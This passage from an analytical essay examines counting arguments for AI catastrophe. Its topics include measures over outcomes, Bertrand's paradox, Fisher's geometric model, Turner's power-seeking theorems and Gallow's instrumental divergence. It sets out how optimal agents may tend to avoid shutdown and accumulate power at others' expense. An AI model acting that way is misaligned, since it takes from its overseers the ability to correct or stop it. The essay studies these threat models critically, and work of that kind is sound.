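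The formula also sets no minimum difference between U and V, so it could apply between people as well as between people and AIs. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while a negative utilitarian cares only about reducing suffering. They may agree about most everyday questions, but Carlsmith points out that with unlimited power the first would seek a universe full of bliss and the second an empty one. Some of his friends would be content with endless repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. If every difference in values led to a random outcome, nearly all of us would be paperclip maximisers by one another's standards, but Carlsmith thinks a great many people would produce something far better than paperclips, even with that much power.

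Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on chance in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*. They expect the distant future to contain joy only if some agent wants it there. An AI that cared only about titanium cubes might still create joy as a by-product of efficient thinking, but they doubt it, because human ways of doing things are rarely the most efficient. Neurons are not the fastest possible computers, and blood could carry more oxygen than ours does. They see no reason why pleasure and pain should be the most efficient way to make decisions. An AI with a thousand strange goals may also have no more use for joy than an AI with one.

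This claim is about what causes joy, so it doesn't depend on how rare joyful outcomes are. Even if half of all possible outcomes were joyful, an AI whose goals neither included joy nor required it might reliably choose from the other half.

### "Probably bad" and "bad on average"

Carlsmith's formula concerns the average value of the space, while premise 2 concerns what nearly all of the space is like, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the present world is worth 10, an empty world is worth 0, and out of every million possible outcomes, 999,999 are empty and one is very good. If the very good outcome is worth 1,000, the average is 0.001, far below the present. If it is worth 100 million, the average is 100, ten times the present's value. In both cases, a randomly drawn outcome would almost certainly be empty.

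Some views of value allow differences this large. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay about how hard it is to reach a near-perfect future, suggest that a civilisation flourishing across a galaxy might have billions of times the value of one that never left our solar system. On such a view, the average outcome could be better than the present even if nearly every outcome were worse.

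Premises 2 and 3 therefore support the conclusion that the outcome will *probably* be bad. To conclude that it will be bad on average, you also need to know how good the best outcomes are, how bad the worst are, and how likely each is. Most people would reject a tiny chance of paradise combined with a near-certainty of extinction, so a probably bad outcome may be enough to worry them. But someone who decides purely by expected value needs to know whether the outcome will be bad on average.

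### Counting outcomes, goals and minds

Premise 2 is about outcomes, but people often support the case with claims about minds. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky writes that the "vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" would spend most of their time repeating the best option they had found. An article called *complexity of value* similarly starts from the premise that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that specified them would be long, and infers that a random artificial general intelligence would be very unlikely to maximise them.

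Most possible outcomes can be bad even when most goals lead to good ones. Most of the thousands of journeys from Manchester to Rome on the booking site are dreadful, but if the traveller had asked for the shortest journey, the fewest changes or the least time in airports, the site would probably have offered her a direct flight. Conversely, half of the journeys could be pleasant even though every objective she could choose was best met by some uncomfortable extreme.

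Counting minds is different from counting possible goals, because some goals are more common than others among the minds that exist. If nearly all customers ask for the shortest journey, the number of worse objectives they could have chosen makes little difference to them. Similarly, how often AIs end up with a particular goal depends on how engineers build and train them, so a long list of possible inhuman goals doesn't show how likely each one is.

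The claim that most possible goals are inhuman might help to show that an AI's objective will differ from V, but it doesn't support premise 2, because it leaves open how much of the outcome space is bad.

### Most arrangements of matter contain no life

The simplest support for premise 2 is that almost any rearrangement of the world's matter would kill every living thing. A blended frog has the same atoms as a living one, but there are vastly more ways to arrange those atoms as pulp than as a frog. The same goes for people, and for the houses and hospitals they depend on. If an outcome has value only when someone is alive to experience it, nearly all arrangements of matter have no value.

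This argument is hard to dispute within its limits. It assumes that the present world is worth more than nothing, and so is better than an empty one, which most people think is true. But it supports the claim that most possible worlds are empty, not that they are horrific. A world full of misery needs living beings in quite particular conditions, so it too is rare among arrangements of atoms.

But a strong optimiser would hardly ever choose a typical arrangement. A universe full of paperclips is highly ordered, and almost as unlike the frog soup as a city is. Yudkowsky calls it moral noise because it is worthless by human standards, not because its atoms are disordered. The relevant outcomes are those that score highest on some objective an AI might have. These may all be extremely rare among arrangements of matter, so we can't infer how many of these outcomes are lifeless from the fact that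 most arrangements are.

A defender of the argument can reply that most objectives don't require anyone to be alive. Making paperclips or titanium cubes doesn't, and Schmidhuber's encrypted stream of 1s requires only the AI itself. But some objectives do require living people, such as getting as many people as possible to finish reading a novel. An AI with that objective might still treat its readers very badly, but critics would need a reason other than lifelessness to expect a bad outcome.

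### Value may need many things at once

A second support for premise 2 is that a good future needs many things to go right together. Suppose it needs 20 features, such as consciousness, friendship, variety and freedom, and each is present in half of all outcomes. If the features are independent of one another, the proportion of outcomes that have all 20 is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

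which is less than one in a million. But if one common cause supplies all 20, they are always present or absent together, and half of all outcomes have everything. Each feature is equally common in the two cases.

Even an imperfect common cause makes it much more likely that all 20 features occur together. If the cause operates in half of all outcomes, and each feature has a 90% chance of being present when it does and a 10% chance when it doesn't, each feature is still present half the time overall. But about 6% of outcomes have all 20, more than 60,000 times as many as if the features were independent.

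Prosperity is one such cause, because it tends to bring better health, more education and more leisure at the same time. People's values are probably more important. Someone who wants a future with friendship in it will usually want freedom and variety too, and will try to secure all three. Yudkowsky holds that valuable things appear because a goal system that values them takes action, so on his view the features of a good future don't vary independently, as 20 coin tosses would. He expects them to disappear together if human values no longer control the future, because they would lose their common cause. That may be right, but multiplying probabilities adds little to the argument.

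The calculation also assumes that a future missing even one feature is worthless or nearly so. Yudkowsky's three imaginary minds make this plausible for boredom, contact with reality and consciousness. But Carlsmith cites Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, who observes that these are rather specific ways for a mind to differ slightly from ours. A future with slightly less music than we would like might be almost as good as an ideal one. Three well-chosen examples can't show how much value we would lose from a typical small change.

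Moorhouse and MacAskill use a model that doesn't need an all-or-nothing assumption. They suggest that the value of the future may be the *product* of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A very low score on one factor then lowers the overall value, however high the others are. They compare this to a person with good friends, enough money and excellent physical health, but severe depression. Only the depression keeps her from a wonderful life, yet her wellbeing may be closer to the average than to what it would be without the depression.

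In their toy version, each of five factors is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a future's value is the product of the five. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.73, but its value is only about 0.03. The mean value of all futures is also about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth about 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Only around 1.5% of futures are worth at least half as much as the 99.9th-percentile future.

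If value works like this, most futures fall far short of the best. But most aren't necessarily worse than the present, because the present may also do badly on some factor. If today's world were worth 0.01 on the same scale, nearly half of the futures in the model would be better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and they ask how easily humanity could reach such a future if it survives. They also describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, wars have ended and animals suffer very little. Hardly anyone would call that a bad surprise, but if value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, this utopia has almost none of the best future's value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on that view an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would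 achieve only a 20-billionth of what was possible.

Other views are less demanding. If there is a fairly low limit to how much value humanity can add, and a large amount of good can make up for a small amount of bad, many different futures come close to the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill examine several views of this kind and think most of those that make a near-best future easy to reach have serious problems. They conclude that near-best futures are probably a narrow target.

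However, they consider only futures in which humanity survives, and they weight each by how likely it would be if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best one. Physically possible arrangements like the frog soup therefore get almost no weight. They also say that people might still hit a narrow target, which they compare to a small island that a ship with good navigation can reach. People might come to agree on what is valuable, or those with different values might compromise and each get most of what they want. The narrowness of the target shows how hard it would be to hit by chance, but the likelihood of hitting it also depends on whether people aim for it.

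### Fisher's geometric model

The third support is that the familiar region lies near a peak, so almost any large change makes things worse. The best-known mathematical version comes from the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1930 compared an organism to a microscope that is nearly in focus. A tiny random turn of the knobs has nearly an even chance of sharpening the image, but turning many of them a long way at random will almost certainly blur it.

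Fisher's geometric model represents an organism as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each trait. One point, the peak, is the best possible combination of traits, and fitness falls steadily with distance from it. The organism is at distance z from the peak. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and helps if the organism ends up closer to the peak.

Let θ be the angle between the step and the straight line to the peak. By the cosine rule, the square of the new distance is

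$$z^2 + r^2 - 2zr\cos\theta,$$

so the step helps only if $\cos\theta > r/2z$. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly always almost at right angles to any line you choose, which makes $\cos\theta$ close to zero. Its typical size is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. This leads to Fisher's result, which Hwang, Park and Krug (2016) restate in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*. When n is large, the probability that a random step helps is approximately

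$$P \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2z}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. The table gives some results for n = 100.

| Distance from peak (z) | Length of step (r) | Chance that the step helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 10 | 10 | Less than one in a million |

Near the peak, increasing the step from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of improvement from nearly a third to well under 1%. A step of 0.5 is much less risky for an organism ten times further away. But however far the organism is from the peak, a step more than twice that distance can't help in any direction, as the last row shows.

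By analogy, if our world is already quite good and has many features that matter, a large random change to all of them would almost certainly make it worse. This is only an illustration, because the model describes organisms, not the value of whole futures. The conclusion also depends heavily on several of the model's assumptions.

The result depends partly on n, the number of dimensions. If n were 9 instead of 100, a step of 0.5 at distance 1 would help nearly a quarter of the time instead of 0.6%. Even in biology, n has to be estimated from data. *Fisher's Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation* (Schneemann, De Sanctis and Welch, 2024) treats it as an effective parameter and estimates it at about 9 from the hatching rates of hybrids between sunfish species, although a sunfish has many more than nine traits. It is not clear what data could be used to estimate n for the future of civilisation.

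The model also assumes that each step can affect every trait at once. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) reviews work by the geneticist Allen Orr, who found that adaptation slows down as organisms become more complex. The slowdown is smaller if each mutation affects only some traits. Similarly, a change to bicycle design is unlikely to harm music and medicine too. Someone who fears a superintelligence can reasonably reply that it would change nearly everything at once, but that is a further claim about what it would do.

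A third assumption is that there is only one peak. If there were other good combinations of features far away, a long step might land near one of them. Yudkowsky's picture of a good future, full of beings whose lives he could never understand, seems a long way from the present, so he can't think everything far away is bad. He could still think good combinations are so thinly scattered that a random step would almost never land near one.

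Finally, Fisher's steps are random. Most mutations that affect fitness may do harm, but organisms still adapt because natural selection tends to preserve the few that help. The biologist Motoo Kimura refined Fisher's account by pointing out that very small mutations are the most likely to help but often disappear by chance because their benefit is so small, so mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation. A strong optimiser is more like selection than like mutation, since it picks a few options out of very many. Its choices would resemble random mutations in their effect on V only if its objective gave it no useful guidance about V, which is premise 3 again.

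### Is the present near a peak?

Moorhouse and MacAskill give strong reasons to doubt that the present is close to the best attainable world. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishments and rigid hierarchies. Often even the victims did not see that these things were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we are living through a moral catastrophe too. Millions of children die each year from diseases that are easy to prevent, and tens of billions of farmed animals lead miserable lives.

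People with very different values also think the world is deeply flawed. Environmentalists point to the destruction of ecosystems, socialists to extreme inequality, opponents of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and many religious believers to the number of people who follow the wrong faith or none. They can't all be right about what the best world would be like, but if any of them is right about what is wrong with this one, the present is far from the peak. Small random changes to society would then be less dangerous than they are near the peak, and well-chosen changes could do a lot of good.

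The world may nevertheless be close to the best it could be in some respects and far from it in others. Humans evolved to live within a narrow range of temperatures and to breathe air with about the present amount of oxygen. They have also spent thousands of years adjusting their surroundings to suit themselves, by draining marshes, breeding crops and building houses. The way people treat one another and animals has much more room for improvement than the amount of oxygen in the air. An AI that changed the atmosphere to cool its computers could kill everyone, however unjust society had been.

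A world can also be at a peak without being very good. Two changes may each do harm alone but help together. For example, removing a bad law might make things worse until a better one is in force. A world where every change does harm on its own is at a local peak, but some combination of changes might still make it much better. Hwang and colleagues found that such local peaks are common in a version of Fisher's model that allows only combinations of a fixed set of mutations. Although the underlying space has one peak, the number of local peaks among the combinations grows exponentially with the number of mutations. So even if most of the changes people have tried made things worse, that is only weak evidence that the present is anywhere near the best.

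The most serious objection to premise 2 is that the present might have little value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. They don't claim that a world frozen in its current state would be worse than extinction, but anyone who did would have to say that the empty outcomes, which make up nearly all arrangements of matter, are better than the familiar region.

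If the present is worth more than an empty world, its faults do little to weaken the premise, because a world can be far from the best and still be better than nearly all the alternatives. In Fisher's model, the only points better than the present are those inside a sphere of radius z around the peak. Suppose the whole space is a sphere around the same peak with twice that radius, so the present is halfway from the peak to the worst points. With 100 dimensions, the better points take up only $(1/2)^{100}$ of the volume, or less than one part in $10^{30}$. Most possible outcomes are then worse than the present, if volume is the right way to measure "most".

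## Whether "most outcomes" has a definite meaning

You can measure "most" in ways other than volume, and in that example the result depends heavily on which you choose. Suppose you pick a distance from the peak, with every distance equally likely, and then a direction. The present is halfway out, so the probability of landing somewhere better is one half, compared with less than one in $10^{30}$ when you measure by volume. The space and the value of every point in it are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the measure, which is the rule that assigns sizes to parts of a space.

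### Why counting is not enough

A pack of cards has 13 spades and 39 other cards, so the claim that most cards are not spades has a clear meaning. Counting works here because the pack is finite, but it doesn't work in an infinite space. Multiplying by ten pairs each number between 0 and 0.1 with exactly one number between 0 and 1, so neither interval has more members. To call the short interval a tenth of the size, you have to measure its length, and length depends on which quantity you put on the axis.

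Infinite lists have a similar problem, because proportions in them can depend on the order. Half of the whole numbers seem to be even, because odd and even numbers alternate in the usual order. If you instead write two odd numbers, then one even number, and so on (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6), every whole number still appears exactly once, but only about a third of any long stretch is even.

People often choose a measure without noticing, by relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when you know of nothing that favours one over another. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that this rule can give several answers to the same question. He considered an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and asked how likely a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of the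 triangle.

- **Random endpoints: 1/3.** Pick two points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at one of your points. The chord is longer than a side only if your other point lies on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle.
- **Random point on a radius: 1/2.** Pick a radius, then a point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at right angles. Turn the triangle so that one side also crosses the radius at right angles. That side cuts the radius in half, so the chord is longer if your point is in the inner half.
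- **Random midpoint: 1/4.** Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint lies inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the problem has one right answer. Bertrand did not say how big the circle was or where it lay, so the answer shouldn't depend on either. If you pick chords by throwing straws from far away onto a circle drawn on the floor, only 1/2 meets this requirement. But Alon Drory replied in 2015 that the same requirement leads to the other answers if you pick chords differently. Throwing a dart to fix the midpoint gives 1/4, and spinning a pointer to choose the endpoints gives 1/3. The question has a definite answer once someone says how to pick the chord.

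### The same futures measured in different ways

The problem also affects claims about value. Suppose that futures differ only in x, the chance that civilisation avoids collapse in any given century, and that a future is good if x is more than 0.9. If you spread probability evenly over x, 10% of futures are good.

You could equally well describe each future by its chance of getting through a thousand years. If the risk is the same in every century and the centuries are independent, that chance is $x^{10}$. A future is good if $x^{10}$ is more than $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. The good futures are the same as before, but if you spread probability evenly over $x^{10}$, 65% of futures are good.

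| What you spread probability evenly over | Share of futures that are good |
|---|---|
| Chance of surviving a decade ($x^{1/10}$) | 1% |
| Chance of surviving a century ($x$) | 10% |
| Chance of surviving a millennium ($x^{10}$) | 65% |
| Chance of surviving ten millennia ($x^{100}$) | More than 99.99% |

Someone who knows nothing about x also knows nothing about $x^{10}$, so ignorance gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

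### What counts as one outcome

Part of the problem remains in finite spaces, because you still have to decide what to count. The booking site might list the same direct flight from Manchester to Rome forty times, once for each combination of fare, seat and meal. Pleasant journeys may therefore be common among listings but rare among routes.

Quantum theory suggests that a limited region with limited energy has finitely many distinguishable states, so in principle you could count the microscopic arrangements of matter in it. Nearly all of them would be lifeless, like the blended frog. You could instead count kinds of society. A historian might list thousands, from fishing villages to empires, and group all the lifeless arrangements under "nobody left", so that most entries on her list would have people in them. Someone else could divide "nobody left" into a universe of paperclips, a universe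 of titanium cubes and so on, until lifeless entries were the majority again.

Physics fixes microscopic arrangements, so they seem less arbitrary than the categories historians invent. But people care about almost none of the differences between arrangements. Moving one molecule of air in your kitchen creates a new arrangement without changing your future in any way that matters to you.

### A dispute about goals

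In 2026 a post on an online forum used Bertrand's paradox to criticise counting arguments in AI safety. A counting argument infers that a result is likely because it occupies most of a space of possibilities. The post's example was the argument that most possible goals for a superintelligence are incompatible with our survival, so a superintelligence will probably kill us. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had already attacked arguments of this kind. The post compared choosing a space to choosing a map projection, such as Mercator's, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa.

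A critic replied in the comments that this only moves the problem up a level, because even if there are many ways to measure the space of goals, goals that include human happiness are rare on almost all of them. The writer answered that this was another counting argument, over measures instead of goals, and was open to the same objection, because saying "almost all measures" requires a way to measure the measures.

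The critic then tried a more concrete case. Some of the possible settings of an enormous neural network's internal numbers would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those would produce a friendly one. Making friendly ones likely would require building a lot of very specific information into the probabilities. The writer thought this a more reasonable starting point but offered a parallel from biology. Of all the possible organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse that DNA could produce, hardly any would have legs, and most would be blobs of brain. Yet evolution produces clever animals with legs quite easily, because legs are useful to them.

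The writer is right that "almost all measures" has no clear meaning on its own. But the critic could claim instead that friendly goals are rare on *every* measure that contains no specific information about people, which doesn't involve counting measures. This is plausible, though engineers train AIs on human writing and reward them for answers that people like, so the process that gives an AI its goals does contain information about people. We would have to study training to find out whether it contains enough of the right kind, because we can't infer that from how rare friendly goals are on other measures.

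### Physics, simplicity and explanation

One of several attempts to find a measure that is not arbitrary comes from physics. Physicists describe a system by the position and momentum of every particle, and treat each complete description as a point in a space called phase space. If you follow a set of states of an isolated system as they change, the set may stretch and twist, but its volume in phase space stays the same. This is a good reason to prefer phase-space volume to an arbitrary choice such as x or $x^{10}$. By this measure, nearly all states are close to equilibrium, with everything evenly mixed at the same temperature and nothing alive. The measure therefore gives a definite meaning to the claim that most arrangements of matter are lifeless.

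However, the same property shows why this is a poor guide to the future. The microscopic states that fit what we know about the world today occupy a minute fraction of the total volume, and the states they turn into over the next hundred years will occupy exactly the same volume. The future will therefore come from a tiny part of phase space, and we can learn very little about that part from the rest. Someone who relied on total volume would have expected a lifeless Earth at any time in the last three billion years.

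Another proposal gives more weight to possibilities with short descriptions. If the shortest computer program that specifies a possibility is L bits long, its weight is proportional to $2^{-L}$. A possibility that needs 50 more bits than another gets about $10^{15}$ times less weight. If human values need a long description, they will have far less weight than a goal like "make titanium cubes". The forum critic used a version of this measure and was willing to bet at odds of nearly a million to one that it would not produce an AI devoted to some arbitrary human interest.

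But the length of a description depends on the programming language. The lengths in any two general-purpose languages can differ only by a limited amount, because you can always add a program that translates one language into the other. That limit may easily be more than 50 bits, which is enough to reverse the comparison. You could design a language in which "what people would want after reflection" was a single instruction. That language would certainly look strange, and the writer of the post conceded that some languages look stranger than others. But an AI trained on human writing might well represent human concepts compactly, so a description that is long in a standard programming language could be short in the terms the AI uses.

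Outcomes with short descriptions aren't always dull either. If simple physical laws and a simple starting point produced our universe, its whole history may have a fairly short description even though the people in it are complicated. So when this measure is applied to outcomes rather than goals, it isn't obvious how much weight it takes away from worlds with people in them.

The philosopher Michael Huemer would restrict the principle of indifference to the quantities that are most basic in the order of explanation. Suppose a coach takes between one and two hours to travel 100 miles. If you spread probability evenly over the time, there is a 50% chance that it takes less than an hour and a half. If you spread it evenly over the average speed, which is between 50 and 100 miles an hour, the chance is 67%. Under Huemer's rule, you would use speed, because the coach's speed explains how long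 the journey takes.

Applied to the example of civilisation's survival, the rule seems to exclude $x^{10}$, since the chance of surviving each century explains the chance of surviving a millennium. But the chance of surviving each decade explains the chance of surviving a century, and the chance of surviving each year explains the chance of surviving a decade. The share of good futures falls with each step, from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%. To know where to stop, we would have to know what ultimately makes civilisations last. Huemer's rule may be the right one, but applying it requires a good theory of how outcomes come about, and someone with that theory could use it directly.

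### "Most" defined by symmetry

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines "most" without measuring the whole space of goals. It studies agents that move between states and receive rewards. A reward function specifies how much reward each state gives. Swapping those rewards among the states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions called an orbit. A claim holds for "most" reward functions, in the paper's sense, if in every orbit at least as many members count for it as against it.

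*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man, a character who eats things in a maze while ghosts chase him. Suppose the game can end in only three ways. If he goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
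|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

For every assignment that makes death the best ending, two make survival better, and the same would be true of any other three different numbers. So Turner and colleagues can prove results that hold in every orbit without deciding how likely each orbit is. They show, roughly, that in environments with the right symmetries, most reward functions make it best to keep options open. An agent that is shut down can't reach any other state, so most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown.

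Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers agents that choose imperfectly, as long as they are "retargetable", which means roughly that changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For example, suppose an agent takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting, dies if the number is 1, and survives otherwise. It survives on five of the six settings without pursuing any goal. An agent that dies on every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If each setting that leads to one set of outcomes has n counterparts that lead to another, and no two settings share a counterpart, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set.

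This definition of "most" is precise and useful, but it still relies on a measure. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they count every member of an orbit equally, although some may be more likely in practice. They also point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so we know something about what it will be. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

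The result also depends on what counts as one state. Suppose the game showed one of three different screens when Pac-Man died, and each had its own reward. Death would then account for three of the five possible endings, and most reward functions would send him to the ghost. Treating the three screens as one state requires a judgement about which differences matter, and that judgement doesn't follow from the symmetry.

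Even where the theorems apply, they describe what agents do and don't directly describe V. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and in one of their examples the action that leads to more power is the best choice for only a third of reward functions. They conjecture that agents will often accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others. You would need to establish that to reach a conclusion about value. You can't reach one by swapping values among outcomes, because although we are unsure what an AI will want, we are not similarly unsure whether mass death is bad.

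### Gallow's test of random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also asks what an agent with random goals would do, and reaches a less alarming answer. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assigns probabilities to how much she would like each possible world. He assumes that her expected liking is the same for every world, that she is as likely to dislike a world as to like it, and that how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes another.

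On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off decision. When she has more than two options, she is more likely to choose some than others, but every option has a reasonable chance. With three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, provided she can care about which act she performs as well as what it leads to.

Gallow does find three biases. Under a slightly stronger assumption about the probabilities, Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. She also tends to preserve her own desires, at least in many simple cases, and to make choices that give her more choices later. For example, if she can take a prize today or wait and pick from nine others, she takes today's prize only if she likes it more than all nine, which is much less likely than liking it more than a given one of them.

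He argues that these biases give only weak support to the conclusion that a superintelligence would destroy us. In one of his examples, Sia can play repeated rounds of Russian roulette or stop at any time, and each round she survives gives her another choice. If she commits to a complete plan at the start, she is much more likely to play than to stop, because more of the plans involve playing. A bias towards having more choices can therefore put her life at risk. He also notes that an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

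One critic answered that comparing two particular plans misses the point, because almost every good plan might begin with improving technology even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. That is correct, and Gallow's prize example works the same way. But the critic's argument only helps if improving technology leads to more of the plans, which depends on Sia's situation. Gallow says he knows a natural way to spread probability over her desires but not over the decisions she might face.

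Gallow's results differ from those of Turner and colleagues partly because he divides up outcomes differently. In their models, the reward depends on the state the agent is in, however it got there. Gallow's worlds include the choice itself, so an AI that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to take time off to kill anyone. His approach seems more realistic in this respect, but it is odd to assume that how much Sia likes a world with a million paperclips is unrelated to how much she likes one with a million and one. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow defended a draft of his paper, describing his method as the most natural he could come up with and asking what distribution his critics would use instead. It is reasonable to ask this of anyone who argues from random goals.

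### Claims that hold on every reasonable measure

You don't need to choose a measure if your conclusion holds on every reasonable one. For example, people might disagree about exactly how randomly thrown darts scatter, but most would agree that a dart will probably miss a target the size of an atom.

The claim about lifeless arrangements has some of this robustness. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with a system's general condition. When a teaspoon of water cools by about 14°C, it loses roughly one joule per kelvin of entropy, which divides the number of possible arrangements by a number with more than $10^{22}$ digits. The entropy difference between a living planet and the same matter at equilibrium is far greater. So even if you made every arrangement with life a trillion times more probable, nearly all of the probability would still go to lifeless ones.

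But this works only for measures that start from microscopic arrangements and adjust their weights by factors that are tiny compared with that number. It doesn't work for a measure based on kinds of society, or on what an AI with human-made training would choose. In the survival example, most futures are bad if you spread probability evenly over $x^6$ and most are good if you spread it evenly over $x^7$. Anyone who claims that most futures are bad on every reasonable measure must explain why using $x^7$ is unreasonable, and can't just say that it gives the wrong answer.

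### Declining to give a single probability

If several reasonable measures disagree, you could refuse to choose between them and represent your beliefs by a set of probabilities. This approach is known as imprecise probability. Someone who accepts both x and $x^{10}$ would say that the probability of a good future is between 10% and 65%.

The writer of the forum post leaned towards this view, and the critic objected with a bet. Suppose you could watch, from another reality, what happens when people build a superintelligence. You win a billion dollars if it doesn't kill everyone and pay one cent if it does. The critic argued that refusing would be absurd, and that if you accept, you must have a probability in mind after all. But anyone who cares only about expected winnings should accept if they think the chance of survival is more than one in 100 billion, so accepting only shows that they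 think it is at least that high. The writer agreed that willingness to bet reveals something about probabilities, but was reluctant to take bets at close to even odds.

A range of probabilities reflects how little we know, but it can leave us unable to decide whether to build an AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building it leads to a future worth 100 if all goes well and 0 if it doesn't, and not building it leads to a future worth 50. If the probability that all goes well is 65%, building is the better choice, and if it is 10%, building is much worse. A cautious person would refuse to build because of the lower figure, while a bolder one might go ahead. They agree about the range of probabilities, so their decisions depend on how they deal with the disagreement between measures.

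It is also hard to learn from evidence when the range is wide. An observation that is ten times as likely in good futures as in bad ones would raise a range of 10–65% to about 53–95%. But if you accept every power of x as a possible measure, the probability of a good future can be anything between 0 and 1. The same is true after the observation, because some measures give a starting probability so low that the observation leaves it close to 0. You can therefore learn from the evidence only if you have a reason to exclude some measures at the start.

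### What survives

The claim that most possible arrangements of matter are lifeless still holds if "most" is measured by phase-space volume. The weaker claim that an AI's goals are unlikely to match ours if nothing in the process that produces them carries information about what we value also still holds. Neither claim shows that most of the outcomes a strong optimiser might bring about are worse than the present.

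That claim could still be true, and it can have a definite meaning if someone describes how the outcomes arise. In Bertrand's problem, the answer is 1/2 if the straws are thrown from far away. Similarly, a particular way of training AIs would produce some goals more often than others, even if nobody can work out how often. The claim is then about how often that process leads to bad outcomes, which could be nearly always or hardly ever.

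The two sides of the forum dispute came fairly close to agreeing on this. The writer accepted that counting gives some evidence, but thought it should be given less weight the further it is from how engineers train AIs. The critic gave illustrative figures, admitting that they were the first that came to mind: an absurdly small chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly, about 20% if the network had first learned from human data, and perhaps 50% after further training. The critic concluded that counting gives some evidence, but that almost all the work lies in finding out what training does.

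## Whether the argument assumes what it sets out to prove

Even if everyone agrees on a measure, and most possible outcomes are worse than the present by that measure, the argument could still be circular, meaning that nobody would accept one of its premises without already believing the conclusion. Critics can make this charge against premise 3, which says that the optimiser's choice will be no better in true value than a random draw, and against premise 2, which says that nearly everything is worse than the familiar region.

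### A random draw is not a neutral assumption

Expecting a random draw involves quite a specific assumption about how U relates to V, even though it can seem natural when you know nothing about an optimiser's objective. Suppose the journeys on the booking site score 40 out of 100 for comfort on average. The cheapest might score only 15, because cheap tickets tend to involve nights on benches, while the one with the fewest changes might score 80. You would expect 40 only if coming top on the objective were unrelated to comfort. Assuming a random draw therefore already assumes that the highest score on U doesn't go with a high score on V.

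People disagree mostly about whether the correlation between U and V will break down. Few would deny that a very powerful AI with no interest in human welfare would be dangerous, but many doubt that engineers will build one. Carlsmith's random-point formula only describes what follows once the correlation has broken down. The reasoning becomes circular only when someone offers the formula as a reason to expect the breakdown.

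Premise 2 has a similar weakness if the only evidence for it is that unfamiliar outcomes seem worse to us. Judging outcomes by present taste would have led Franklin to condemn our world, and it assumes that only familiar things are good.

How far this damages the premise depends on the outcome. People who think a lifeless world is worthless usually think so because nobody is there to experience anything, and they can hold that view without any attachment to the present. They can't dismiss a world full of strange but conscious inhabitants for the same reason, and would have to look at how those inhabitants live. Anyone who moves directly from "unlike anything we know" to "worse" runs into this problem, which Yudkowsky mostly avoids because he expects the best futures to be strange.

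### An argument that networks can only memorise

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a post on the AI Optimists blog, Belrose and Pope applied the same style of reasoning to a question whose answer was already known. Engineers train a neural network on a set of examples by adjusting its internal numbers until it answers them correctly. They hope the network will generalise, which means doing well on new cases too. A network that does well only on its training examples has overfitted.

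To generalise, a network has to give particular answers to questions outside its training data. An overfitted network can answer those questions in any way, so there are far more ways to overfit than to generalise. By the logic of a counting argument, training should nearly always produce networks that overfit.

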